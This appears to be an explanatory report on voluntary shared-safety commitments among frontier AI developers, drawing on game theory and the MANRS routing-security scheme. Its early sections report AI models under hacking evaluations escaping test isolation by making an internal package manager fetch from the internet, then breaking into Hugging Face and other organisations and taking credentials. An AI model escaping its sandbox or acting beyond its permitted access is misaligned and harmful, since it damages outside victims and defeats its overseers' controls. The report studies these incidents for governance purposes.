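# Voluntary minimum-practice commitments among AI developers

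## What a minimum-practice commitment is

In a minimum-practice commitment, organisations that share a risk agree on a short list of precautions, put their names on a public list, and each carry out the precautions on the understanding that the others will do the same. An incident in July 2026 shows why anyone would want such a commitment among AI companies. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, under lighter safeguards than it applies to its products. The models got out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data.

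OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company delayed some training runs afterwards. But the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models exploited Hugging Face's own weaknesses, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This is a case of interdependent security, in which a party's risk depends on others' precautions as well as its own. It is an open question whether frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, can govern such a risk among themselves with a list of shared precautions, as network operators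 have tried to do for internet routing.

### The three parts of a scheme

A **minimum practice** is a specific action that every participant agrees to carry out, though some will already do more. It is meant to be clear enough that an engineer can tell on any given day whether the company is following it.

The July incident suggests what a minimum-practice commitment might look like. OpenAI had cut its test machines off from the internet but let them fetch software from an internal package manager, a service that stores ready-made components. That service could reach the internet, and the models made it send requests on their behalf. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. A minimum practice could require that no test of hacking ability run on a machine that can reach the internet, directly or through another service. This wording is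 hypothetical, and developers would have to argue over exceptions, but it leaves much less room for dispute than a promise to test responsibly.

The **participant list** is the public record of which organisations have joined and, in stricter schemes, whether they comply. Customers and insurers can use it to hold companies to their promises and to notice which companies never joined, so joining affects a company's reputation. The more valuable a place on the list is, the more a company gains by becoming a free rider, which benefits from the scheme's good name without doing the work it requires. It therefore matters whether the list records signatures or conduct, and whether the organisers are willing to delist participants, either by removing them or by marking them as non-compliant.

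A **reciprocal commitment** is a promise whose force depends on what other parties promise or do. It is meant to remove the fear of being the only one to bear the burden.

Competition is one reason for developers to make these commitments. A developer that spends an extra month securing its tests may fall a month behind a rival. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want shared industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". Both companies would help write those practices, so their support is weak evidence that the practices would be demanding, though it is better evidence that the companies do fear such a race.

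The other source is futility. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) looked at why secure versions of internet protocols spread slowly. They found that even where the cost was manageable, the benefit to each actor could be negligible unless all the others adopted the secure version too. A careful company that adopts alone may then spend money on protection it does not get. If its promise binds only while others keep theirs, the company risks less by going first. The strictest form is a threshold commitment, which binds nobody until a stated number or set of parties has joined.

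Reciprocity can also undermine a commitment, since one company's departure gives the rest a reason to leave. Many public pledges avoid the problem by leaving reciprocity out. For example, sixteen organisations made the same promises at the 2024 Seoul summit, but nothing in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) makes one signatory's duty depend on another's conduct.

### How it differs from other instruments

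Several other arrangements cover some of the same ground, and public debate often runs them together.

The instrument closest to a minimum-practice commitment is a developer's own **safety framework**, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Companies began to publish these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework can be more detailed and more demanding than any shared minimum. But a company can rewrite its own framework, even just after a competitor releases something better, whereas no participant can lower a shared minimum alone. A scheme may also include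 publishing a framework among its minimum practices.

A **statement of principles** sets out values. In December 2026 King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that he developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. They include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). A company would be unlikely to admit breaching that principle, and an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. The drafters did not intend a system of rules. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers still had to turn it into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and then testing and monitoring the system as it changes (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).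 Minimum practices begin where principles are turned into actions like these. The signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge of September 2026, came closer to a minimum practice when they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), because this is a specific action that each company either will or will not have taken by the deadline.

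**Technical standards** are also specific, but companies follow them so that their products work with other companies' products. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, sets a single format in which AI agents can call on outside tools such as databases. OpenAI began to support it a few months later without any treaty or pledge. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, meaning that the format becomes more useful to each adopter as others adopt it. A company that departs from the format loses that compatibility, whereas a company that tests its models carelessly faces no such immediate consequence. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that industry standards usually deal with how a technology works and seldom with its effects on people, and it argues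 for "behavioral standards" that would cover company conduct. A minimum practice is a behavioural standard in this sense, applied to safety.

A **law** binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt fast enough. For example, he writes, lawmakers based many legal thresholds on a model's characteristics before developers began to train "reasoning" models in a new way, and those thresholds would have missed the new models, which were plainly at the frontier. Ball would attach duties to the company instead of the model, as a participant list already does because its members are companies.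 Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

Lastly, some agreements are backed by **verification**, which means confirming that a party does what it promised, using evidence that doesn't rest on its own word. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one such agreement, a conditional AI safety treaty. It argues partly that high-risk industries commonly undergo audits of their information security and governance, so AI developers can reasonably expect the same. A minimum-practice scheme can start with self-reports alone, which makes it quicker to set up and easier to cheat. If the participants later admit outside auditors, the scheme moves some way towards a verified agreement.

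### What "voluntary" can mean

People use the word "voluntary" both for promises that a company can break without consequence and for rules that no sensible company would ignore. It is more useful to ask what happens to a company that refuses a commitment or breaks it, and who imposes the consequences.

The Dumfries House Principles are at the bottom of the scale, where nothing happens to a developer that breaks its commitments. The White House Accord started close to the bottom, with commitments that were only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

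A scheme that delists defaulters puts slightly more pressure on developers, though how much more depends on whether any buyer or investor reads the list. Schemes that reward joining exert more pressure still. Ball proposes that private bodies, under government authorisation and oversight, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to pay damages in civil suits, when a customer misuses their models. A developer could legally decline certification, but it would remain exposed to liability that its certified competitors would avoid.

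At the top of the scale, those who refuse to comply can lose access to a market. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering. Brookings notes that those standards were not voluntary in practice, because non-compliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets. The same commentary concludes that anything resting on voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion". That is a fair description of commitments at the bottom of the scale but too sweeping for those in the middle, where a company may have good commercial reasons to comply with a rule that no statute imposes. The money-laundering standards had a gatekeeper, and an AI scheme would need one too, perhaps a government purchaser, an insurer or a large cloud provider that turns away developers who are not on the list.

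### Four tests

Four questions serve to judge any such scheme, whatever its place on that scale:

- **Changed behaviour.** Do participants act differently from how they would have acted anyway?
- **Less harm to others.** Do the practices reduce the damage that a participant can do to outsiders?
- **Coverage.** Has the scheme signed up the companies whose lapses matter most?
- **Visible and answerable breaches.** Can somebody notice when a participant defaults, and does anything follow?

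Changed behaviour is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Several companies were already publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the signatories at Seoul promised to do so, so crediting the Seoul promise with every existing framework overstates its effect. Similarly, OpenAI tightened its test environments after July 2026 because of its own incident. If it later joined a scheme that required those measures, its compliance would be little evidence that the scheme had changed its behaviour. Better evidence would come from a company that had no such practice, joined, and then adopted it despite some disadvantage to itself.

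Whether a practice protects outsiders depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as which models it covers. The model that did most to bring about the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring thorough checks before public release would not have applied to that model, so the intrusion would have happened even if every participant had been following the rule in July.

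A long list of signatories can hide gaps in coverage, and ten signatures may protect less than five from the right companies. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 rests on the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks it addresses alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Ten AI companies endorsed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

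It helps that, as Ball observes, few firms build frontier systems. But he estimated in 2025 that a capability available only at high cost becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its own models showed in July. A list that includes every important company today may omit several next year, so the organisers would have to keep recruiting.

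The July timeline suggests that an outsider with only a public list and a yearly self-report would have very little chance of detecting a breach, because OpenAI itself was slow to understand what was happening on its machines. In late May, one of its internal teams had seen agents posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant that activity was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert at OpenAI set off the investigation that traced it to OpenAI's own models.

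Someone must also be ready to act when a breach is discovered. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Declaration. But he told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up, because earlier pledges had not worked. That is one expert's reading of the record, and he treats regulators as the only possible source of consequences. A participant that breaches its commitment could also be delisted or lose a customer's contract, and the other participants could have the right to suspend their own promises. If a scheme settles none of these consequences in advance, each participant has to decide alone whether to react to a breach, and reacting may harm its own interests.

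## Establishing how one developer's safety depends on another's

A developer has reason to care whether its competitors keep a promise only if their lapses harm it. Anyone who proposes a shared commitment therefore has to show how that harm would occur, and there are four main possibilities. A careless developer may damage others directly, through its AI agents or a model stolen from it. Developers may rely on the same supplier, so that one fault affects all of them. Competition may push a careful developer to drop precautions that its rivals have already dropped. And the public and regulators may hold the whole industry responsible for one company's actions. The events of 2026 support some of these possibilities much better than others.

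### Direct harm

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the July break-in forced the company to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise users to replace their access tokens. Its staff used AI tools to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later added that its models also used four accounts on four other online services.

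OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. One run affected 15 systems, including those of a company the model had not set out to attack.

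Most of these facts come from the companies responsible, which have an interest in describing their failures mildly. But they are also admissions, and Hugging Face's separate account supports the most serious one. The reports establish that a developer can harm outsiders, but they give much less support to the claim that frontier developers have harmed one another. Hugging Face is not itself a frontier developer, and it found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies download from it.

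If the victims of a lapse are outsiders, one developer gains little directly from another's care, so a reciprocal commitment gives neither much in return. For the commitment to benefit them, lapses must hurt developers in some other way, such as through a lawsuit, a lost customer or a new rule.

Theft is a more plausible way for one developer's lapse to hurt another. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the safeguards its developer runs around it. Anthropic's tests give an idea of the difference, because the models ran without the usual monitoring and misuse filters, and the company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did. A developer gains less from guarding its own weights if a thief can take a comparable model from a competitor. But none of the incidents described here involved a stolen model,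 so this part of the case rests on reasoning rather than the 2026 record.

### Shared testers and suppliers

The evidence is strongest for dependence through a common supplier. Irregular tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models for several leading developers. In one of its tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain, and the test machines could reach the internet although the developers believed they could not. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. The OpenAI case, which Willison (2026) recorded on his weblog, was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to ETV Bharat's *Google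 Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Four competitors with different models and safety teams had similar accidents because they used the same tester.

Sources disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular could remove a fault confined to one scenario by withdrawing that scenario, but a fault in how the company controlled internet access would have exposed other scenarios too. The wider fault seems more likely, because Irregular itself said that most of the issues came from internet access controls.

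Accidents of this kind are rare enough that a developer working alone could miss them, so developers depend on each other to report accidents as well as prevent them. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's count was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but Irregular did not tell the affected developers until late July. By then OpenAI had published its report, Anthropic had searched its records because of that report, and Irregular had disabled the faulty test after working with a customer.

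Replacing Irregular would not end the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. The same few public and private testers will probably keep having to decide whether to allow internet access when they test models for all the large developers, so a rule for making that decision could protect several developers at once.

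### Competitive pressure

Precautions take time. OpenAI said that the stricter controls it introduced after July came "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic stopped all its tests of hacking ability on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious records. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests that may include thousands of simulations on several models. Even one extra week spent checking every connection would be a long delay on that schedule.

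It is harder to show that a competitor's progress caused a developer to skip a precaution. Anthropic and Irregular both describe misunderstandings and oversights, and neither attributes them to time pressure. Companies have little reason to record that they dropped a check to keep up, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a team skipped it from haste or carelessness.

The available evidence, such as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's stated fear of a race to the bottom, is indirect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. A chief executive who thought his company could slow down alone without falling behind would have less need to ask others to join. But such a call is easy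 to make, and a company near the front may benefit if everyone agrees to hold their positions. The evidence from 2026 makes competitive pressure plausible but does not show how strong it is.

### Shared reputation and regulation

The companies' statements suggest that they expect the public to judge them together. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then noted, among other differences, that its own models had gone through a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. Meta said that its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack. The companies would need to draw these distinctions only if readers might otherwise overlook them, and many did. Hindustan Times described a single "string of breaches" by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and named it as the reason for Amodei's call.

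A shared reputation gives each developer a reason to want higher standards among its competitors, but also a reason to keep quiet about its own incidents. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. A developer that says nothing can still learn from what others disclose, while avoiding the bad publicity they accept by disclosing it.

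The evidence on regulation is more mixed. Reuters reported on September 30, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the US Federal Trade Commission was conducting an industry-wide investigation. This supports the view that a regulator may treat the developers as a group. But Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it is weak evidence that one company's accident led to the investigation of the others. President Trump also rejected limits on AI development that month, so it is unclear whether a serious accident would lead to new rules for all developers.

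### A model with two firms

These channels show that developers affect one another, but not whether promising to take precautions would change what they do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies that question for any group of firms whose risk depends partly on what the others do. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still reach its aircraft in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

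In the simplest version there are two identical firms, and each decides once whether to pay for protection. The model needs four quantities:

- **L** is the loss that a firm suffers in an accident. Here it is 100.
- **p** is the chance that an unprotected firm has an accident of its own. Here it is 0.1.
- **q** is the chance that an unprotected rival causes the firm a loss. Here it is 0.2.
- **c** is the cost of protection.

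The figures are illustrative, not estimates for AI. Setting q above p makes a careless firm more likely to hurt its neighbour than itself, which is at least possible for a developer whose agents attack other people's systems. Protection removes all of a firm's own risk but none of the risk from its rival. The table gives Firm A's expected costs, and Firm B's are the same with the roles reversed.

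| Firm A | Firm B | Expected cost to Firm A | If c = 9 | If c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Protects | c | 9 | 12 |
| Does not protect | Protects | pL | 10 | 10 |
| Protects | Does not protect | c + qL | 29 | 32 |
| Does not protect | Does not protect | pL + (1 − p)qL | 28 | 28 |

The last row reflects Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that two accidents do no more damage than one, as when an aircraft can be destroyed only once. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of an accident of its own, which gives an expected loss of 10. Its rival's carelessness can make a difference only in the other 90% of cases, so it adds 0.9 × 20, or 18, for a total of 28.

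If Firm B protects itself, protection reduces Firm A's expected loss by 10. If Firm B does not, protection reduces Firm A's expected loss by only 8, from 28 to 20, before counting the cost of protection. Protection is worth less in the second case because Firm A may pay for it and still suffer the loss.

When protection costs 9, each firm will pay for it if the other does, because going unprotected would have an expected cost of 10. If the other does not protect, neither will pay, because the expected cost would be 29 with protection and 28 without it. There are two stable outcomes: both firms protect at a cost of 9 each, or neither does at an expected cost of 28 each. Kunreuther and Heal call this a coordination problem. Both firms prefer the first outcome, and each needs only a good reason to believe that the other will protect.

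**When protection costs 12**, a firm does better without it whatever the other does. It pays 10 instead of 12 if its rival protects, and 28 instead of 32 if its rival does not. Both end up unprotected at an expected cost of 28 each, although each would pay only 12 if both protected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Assurance that the rival will protect does not help, because a firm certain of this can still save 2 by breaking its own promise.

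With these figures, a firm will protect itself without any agreement if the cost is below 8. Between 8 and 10, assurance that the other firm will do the same can be enough. Between 10 and 28, both firms would benefit from a binding rule, but neither has a reason to keep a promise that isn't enforced. Above 28, protection costs the two firms more than it saves them. An exchange of promises can therefore work over a range of only 2, compared with a range of 18 where the firms would need a binding rule.

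For AI developers, the range in which a promise fails may be even larger. Hugging Face suffered much of the damage in July, and it would not be a party to a promise between developers. A precaution that mostly benefits outsiders can be good for society overall and still leave every participant worse off.

### What would change the result

Even a small penalty can turn the dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose that protection costs 12 and that a firm without it loses a further 3, perhaps because customers leave when a scheme's organisers delist it. If the rival protects, going unprotected now costs 13 rather than 12, so each firm will keep its promise if it expects the other to do so. If the rival does not protect, going unprotected costs 31, still less than the 32 a firm would bear by protecting alone, so neither will act first. A penalty above 4 would lead each firm to protect whatever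 the other did.

Another remedy Kunreuther and Heal consider is to make a careless firm liable for the damage it does to others. The firm would then protect itself whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, which is 30 here. But they warn that establishing who caused a loss can be slow and expensive. Investigators needed months to trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. AI agents present similar difficulties. Hugging Face could describe in detail what had happened to its systems but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI supplied the answer five days later. After the Irregular cases, The Record reported that significant questions about legal liability remained open.

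Kunreuther and Heal suggest another remedy: the airlines' association could have required its members to screen bags, and members could have refused bags from airlines that did not. The refusal would enforce the rule because airlines outside the agreement would lose business. A model tester such as Irregular could be a similar gatekeeper for AI developers, though a weak one if the developers could run the same tests themselves.

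### More than two firms

As the number of firms grows, the risk each one faces from the others depends largely on whether one lapse can hurt many of them at once. A bomb in a transferred bag destroys one aircraft, and with more airlines, the bag is less likely to reach any particular one. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so each careless member adds to the risk of all the rest. Kunreuther and Heal show that on a very large network where no one else is protected, protecting one's own machine has almost no benefit.

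The 2026 incidents look more like the virus. One of Anthropic's test runs affected 15 systems, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also used accounts on four other services. Suppose there are five developers, the figures are the same as in the two-firm example, and any careless developer can harm all the others. Protection is then worth 10 to a developer when the other four are careful, 8 when one of them is careless, 6.4 when two are, 5.1 when three are and 4.1 when all four are.

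If protection costs 7, no developer will pay for it alone. But once three have paid, each of the remaining two faces only one careless competitor, which makes protection worth 8 to each of them, so they will pay too. If the cost is 9, four developers have to move before the last one will follow. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, call the smallest group that can trigger this change the minimum critical coalition, and show that starting with it is the cheapest way to get everyone to protect. A threshold commitment can work the same way if its organisers set the threshold at that group's size. It will not help if the cost is above 10, because the last developer then has no reason to protect even when all the others have.

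### Weakest-link, total-effort and best-effort safety

Kunreuther and Heal treat each firm's lapse as a separate source of danger. Precautions can combine in other ways, and how they combine determines whose precautions matter most. In **weakest-link** safety, the least careful party sets the level of protection for everyone. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) illustrates this with a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along a section of the coast, and the sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest. In **total-effort** safety, everyone's contributions add up, as when neighbours fill sandbags for a single wall. In **best-effort** safety, which Hirshleifer called "best shot", only the largest contribution counts. His example is several missile batteries defending one city, where a single hit on the incoming missile is enough.

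Hal Varian (2004) applied the same distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his basic models of total effort and best effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. When safety depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety, and nobody else has a reason to do more.

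Some AI risks, such as the theft of dangerous models, are close to weakest-link problems. A thief who needs a model of a certain ability can target the least secure company that has one, so extra security at the others does little to prevent the theft. A scheme against theft therefore needs nearly every developer at that level of ability to join, and it should focus on raising the standard of the weakest. The same would be true of any accident so severe that one occurrence would be a disaster for everyone.

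Accidents like those of 2026 are closer to the total-effort case. Each break-in does its own damage, so if two developers out of five improve their test environments, there will probably be fewer victims even if the other three do nothing. A scheme that covers only some developers can therefore still be worthwhile. The weakest-link case also applies in part, because the public may react to the worst incident rather than the average. But Anthropic and Meta took pains to distinguish their own cases, which suggests that companies think a good record still matters.

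Finding a fault in a shared testing service is a best-effort task, meaning that the result depends on whoever searches most thoroughly. Once one customer had helped Irregular identify the problem, Irregular could correct it for the rest. The danger is that each customer leaves the search to somebody else, and requiring the same modest check from all of them would not help much. A scheme would do better to ensure that someone searches thoroughly and to require whoever finds a fault to tell the others.

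### A race to finish first

None of these models includes competition. In Kunreuther and Heal's, a precaution costs money but does not let a rival get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its system does no harm. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0. If the winner's system is safe, the winner receives 1 and each other team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

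Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.3. The follower's payoff is then nearly s − 0.3, compared with 0.4s if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is better whenever s is above 0.5. A leader that wants to stay in front therefore limits its safety to 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the follower would have no reason to overtake, and the leader could be fully safe.

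If both teams keep to an agreed minimum safety level of 0.7, the follower can no longer overtake, so the leader can raise its own level to 1. The follower also gains, because its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but it could get nearly 0.7 by secretly breaking the agreement. Competitors who agreed to a shared minimum would therefore have good reason to want proof that the others were complying.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding the winner. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a reason for caution about schemes that publish detailed capability test results. It is not a reason against publishing which precautions each company takes, because the added danger in the model comes from teams knowing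 who is ahead.

The race model fits a contest with one decisive prize. Developers today, however, sell competing products and release new models repeatedly, so a company that falls a month behind can often catch up. The race model better describes how developers might behave if they believed that the first to reach some level of capability would keep its lead permanently.

### What the models leave out

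Developers differ in how much precautions cost them and how much they have to lose. Suppose, with the earlier figures, that protection costs Firm A 12 and Firm B only 7. Firm B will protect whatever Firm A does, but Firm A will never protect. Firm B then bears an expected cost of 27, of which 20 comes from Firm A's failure to protect. If Firm A protected, Firm B would gain 20 and Firm A would lose only 2. Identical promises cannot solve this, but Firm B could cover Firm A's loss, for instance by sharing its security tools. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal parties and sets out conditions under which one party's decision to protect can lead others to follow in turn. A well-funded developer and a new competitor with little to lose may need different incentives to accept the same minimum.

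**Unknown probabilities.** The firms in the two-firm model know p and q exactly. When protection costs 9, they face a coordination problem if p is 0.10. If p is 0.08, protection is never worth 9 to either firm, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 0.12, each will protect itself without any agreement. Nobody can estimate the chance of a serious AI accident to within two percentage points, so developers may disagree about which situation they are in. OpenAI described the July break-in as unprecedented, which means there was no record from which to calculate its likelihood. A developer that thinks accidents are rare will see an agreement as a burden with little benefit, even if its competitors sincerely believe it is in everyone's interest.

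One party's precautions can also hurt others, though all these models assume that they either help others or have no effect on them. After the break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. It said that this was not an argument against such filters. Still, a minimum practice that required every developer to block such requests could leave victims of the next attack with fewer tools to investigate it, unless the practice also provided a way for them to get access.

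The firms in the two-firm model choose only once, but real developers deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to a broken promise. Repetition can make cooperation possible even at a cost of 12, as long as the other developers find out when one breaks its promise.

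## A long-running example: norms for internet routing security

Network operators have run a scheme of this kind, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), since 2014. It combines a short list of actions, a public list of participants and a procedure for removing those that fall short. Independent researchers have measured how well participants keep their commitments, so MANRS is one of the better sources of evidence on whether such a scheme can work.

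### How a false route spreads

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcement on to their own neighbours, until networks around the world have a path to those addresses. The Border Gateway Protocol, which carries the announcements, has no built-in way to check that they are true. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, will receive traffic meant for those addresses from every network that accepts the announcement.

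In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. The route covered a narrower block than YouTube's own announcement, and routers prefer the narrower of two matching routes. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, accepted the route and passed it on. For about two hours, YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*.

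Pakistan Telecom could have prevented this by keeping the announcement inside its own network, and PCCW could have prevented it by checking whether its customer had any right to the addresses. But neither company was the main victim. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) points out that a false route more often harms an internet provider's customers than the provider itself, so providers have a weak incentive to pay for precautions.

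### What operators promise

The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, launched MANRS in November 2014. CircleID's *New MANRS initiative aims to improve security of internet routing* (2014) listed nine early participants, including Comcast and NTT. MANRS (2017) asked operators to recognise "the interdependent nature of the global routing system", and said it had chosen actions that cost each operator little compared with the common benefit.

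MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* (2021) sets out four actions for network operators, three of which are mandatory. MANRS still listed it as the approved text in April 2026.

| Action | What the operator does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filtering | Announces only addresses that it or its customers have the right to use, and checks its customers' announcements | Mandatory |
| 2. Anti-spoofing | Blocks data packets that carry a forged sender's address | Recommended |
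| 3. Coordination | Keeps its contact details up to date and responds to incidents | Mandatory |
| 4. Publishing routing data | Records in a public database which routes it intends to announce | Mandatory |

To filter announcements, an operator has to check them against a published record of who may use the addresses. Operators have used routing registries for this since the 1990s, but some entries are out of date. A newer system, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a cryptographic statement naming the networks that may announce it. MANRS recommends signed statements but also accepts registry entries.

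Anti-spoofing deals with a different danger, which is that attackers who flood a victim with traffic often forge the sender's address on each packet. The network where the packets start is well placed to stop them. MANRS also has programmes for other kinds of organisation, and it makes anti-spoofing mandatory for cloud providers and content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their users).

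All participants accept the same norms, so the norms are mutual in that sense. They are not a reciprocal commitment, because nothing in the operators' rules makes one participant's duty depend on what the others do.

### Admission, grading and removal

An applicant has to explain how it builds its filters, how often it updates them and how it checks that customers hold the addresses they announce. Its networks must have been active for at least three months without announcing addresses they had no right to. It must have published data for all its routes, and its contact person must answer a verification email within 72 hours. MANRS can grant exceptions to these requirements, and it can admit an operator once half of that operator's networks conform.

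After joining, an operator must keep published data for at least 90% of its routes. It must act on a routing incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and notify MANRS within 72 hours if the incident caused noticeable disruption. MANRS may name the operator publicly and announce that it has asked for an explanation.

MANRS monitors operators through its Observatory, a website that uses public routing data to grade each one as Ready, Aspiring or Lagging. The Observatory opened in 2019. Three years later, Du and colleagues found that the Internet Society was publishing only aggregate figures and sending operators their own results privately, although The Register had already described the site, in the headline of *Mind your MANRS* (2019), as naming and shaming. Operators' grades were public by 2026, according to MANRS's *Community Survey Results*.

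MANRS may suspend an operator that falls short, and it marks suspensions on its website. If the operator has not fixed the problem within six months, MANRS may remove it from the list, and it then loses the right to use the logo and cannot reapply for a year. Under the charter that MANRS (2025) approved, the secretariat conducts audits and decides on suspensions, and a committee whose members are mostly elected by the participants hears appeals.

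The rules are most specific about the offences that are easiest to prove. MANRS can suspend an operator for leaving a message unanswered for 72 hours or for staying below the 90% threshold for three months. It sets no comparable limit for filtering, which does the most to stop false routes from spreading, and relies instead on a general clause about "persistent non-conformance".

Enforcement has also been light. Du and colleagues checked 12 weekly snapshots of published routing data between February and May 2022 and found 35 participating networks below the threshold in every one. All 35 were still on the list at the end. Some may have had exceptions, and the threshold applies to an operator as a whole, so a large operator can meet it even if a few of its networks don't. Even so, the snapshots covered about three months, the period after which MANRS may suspend an operator.

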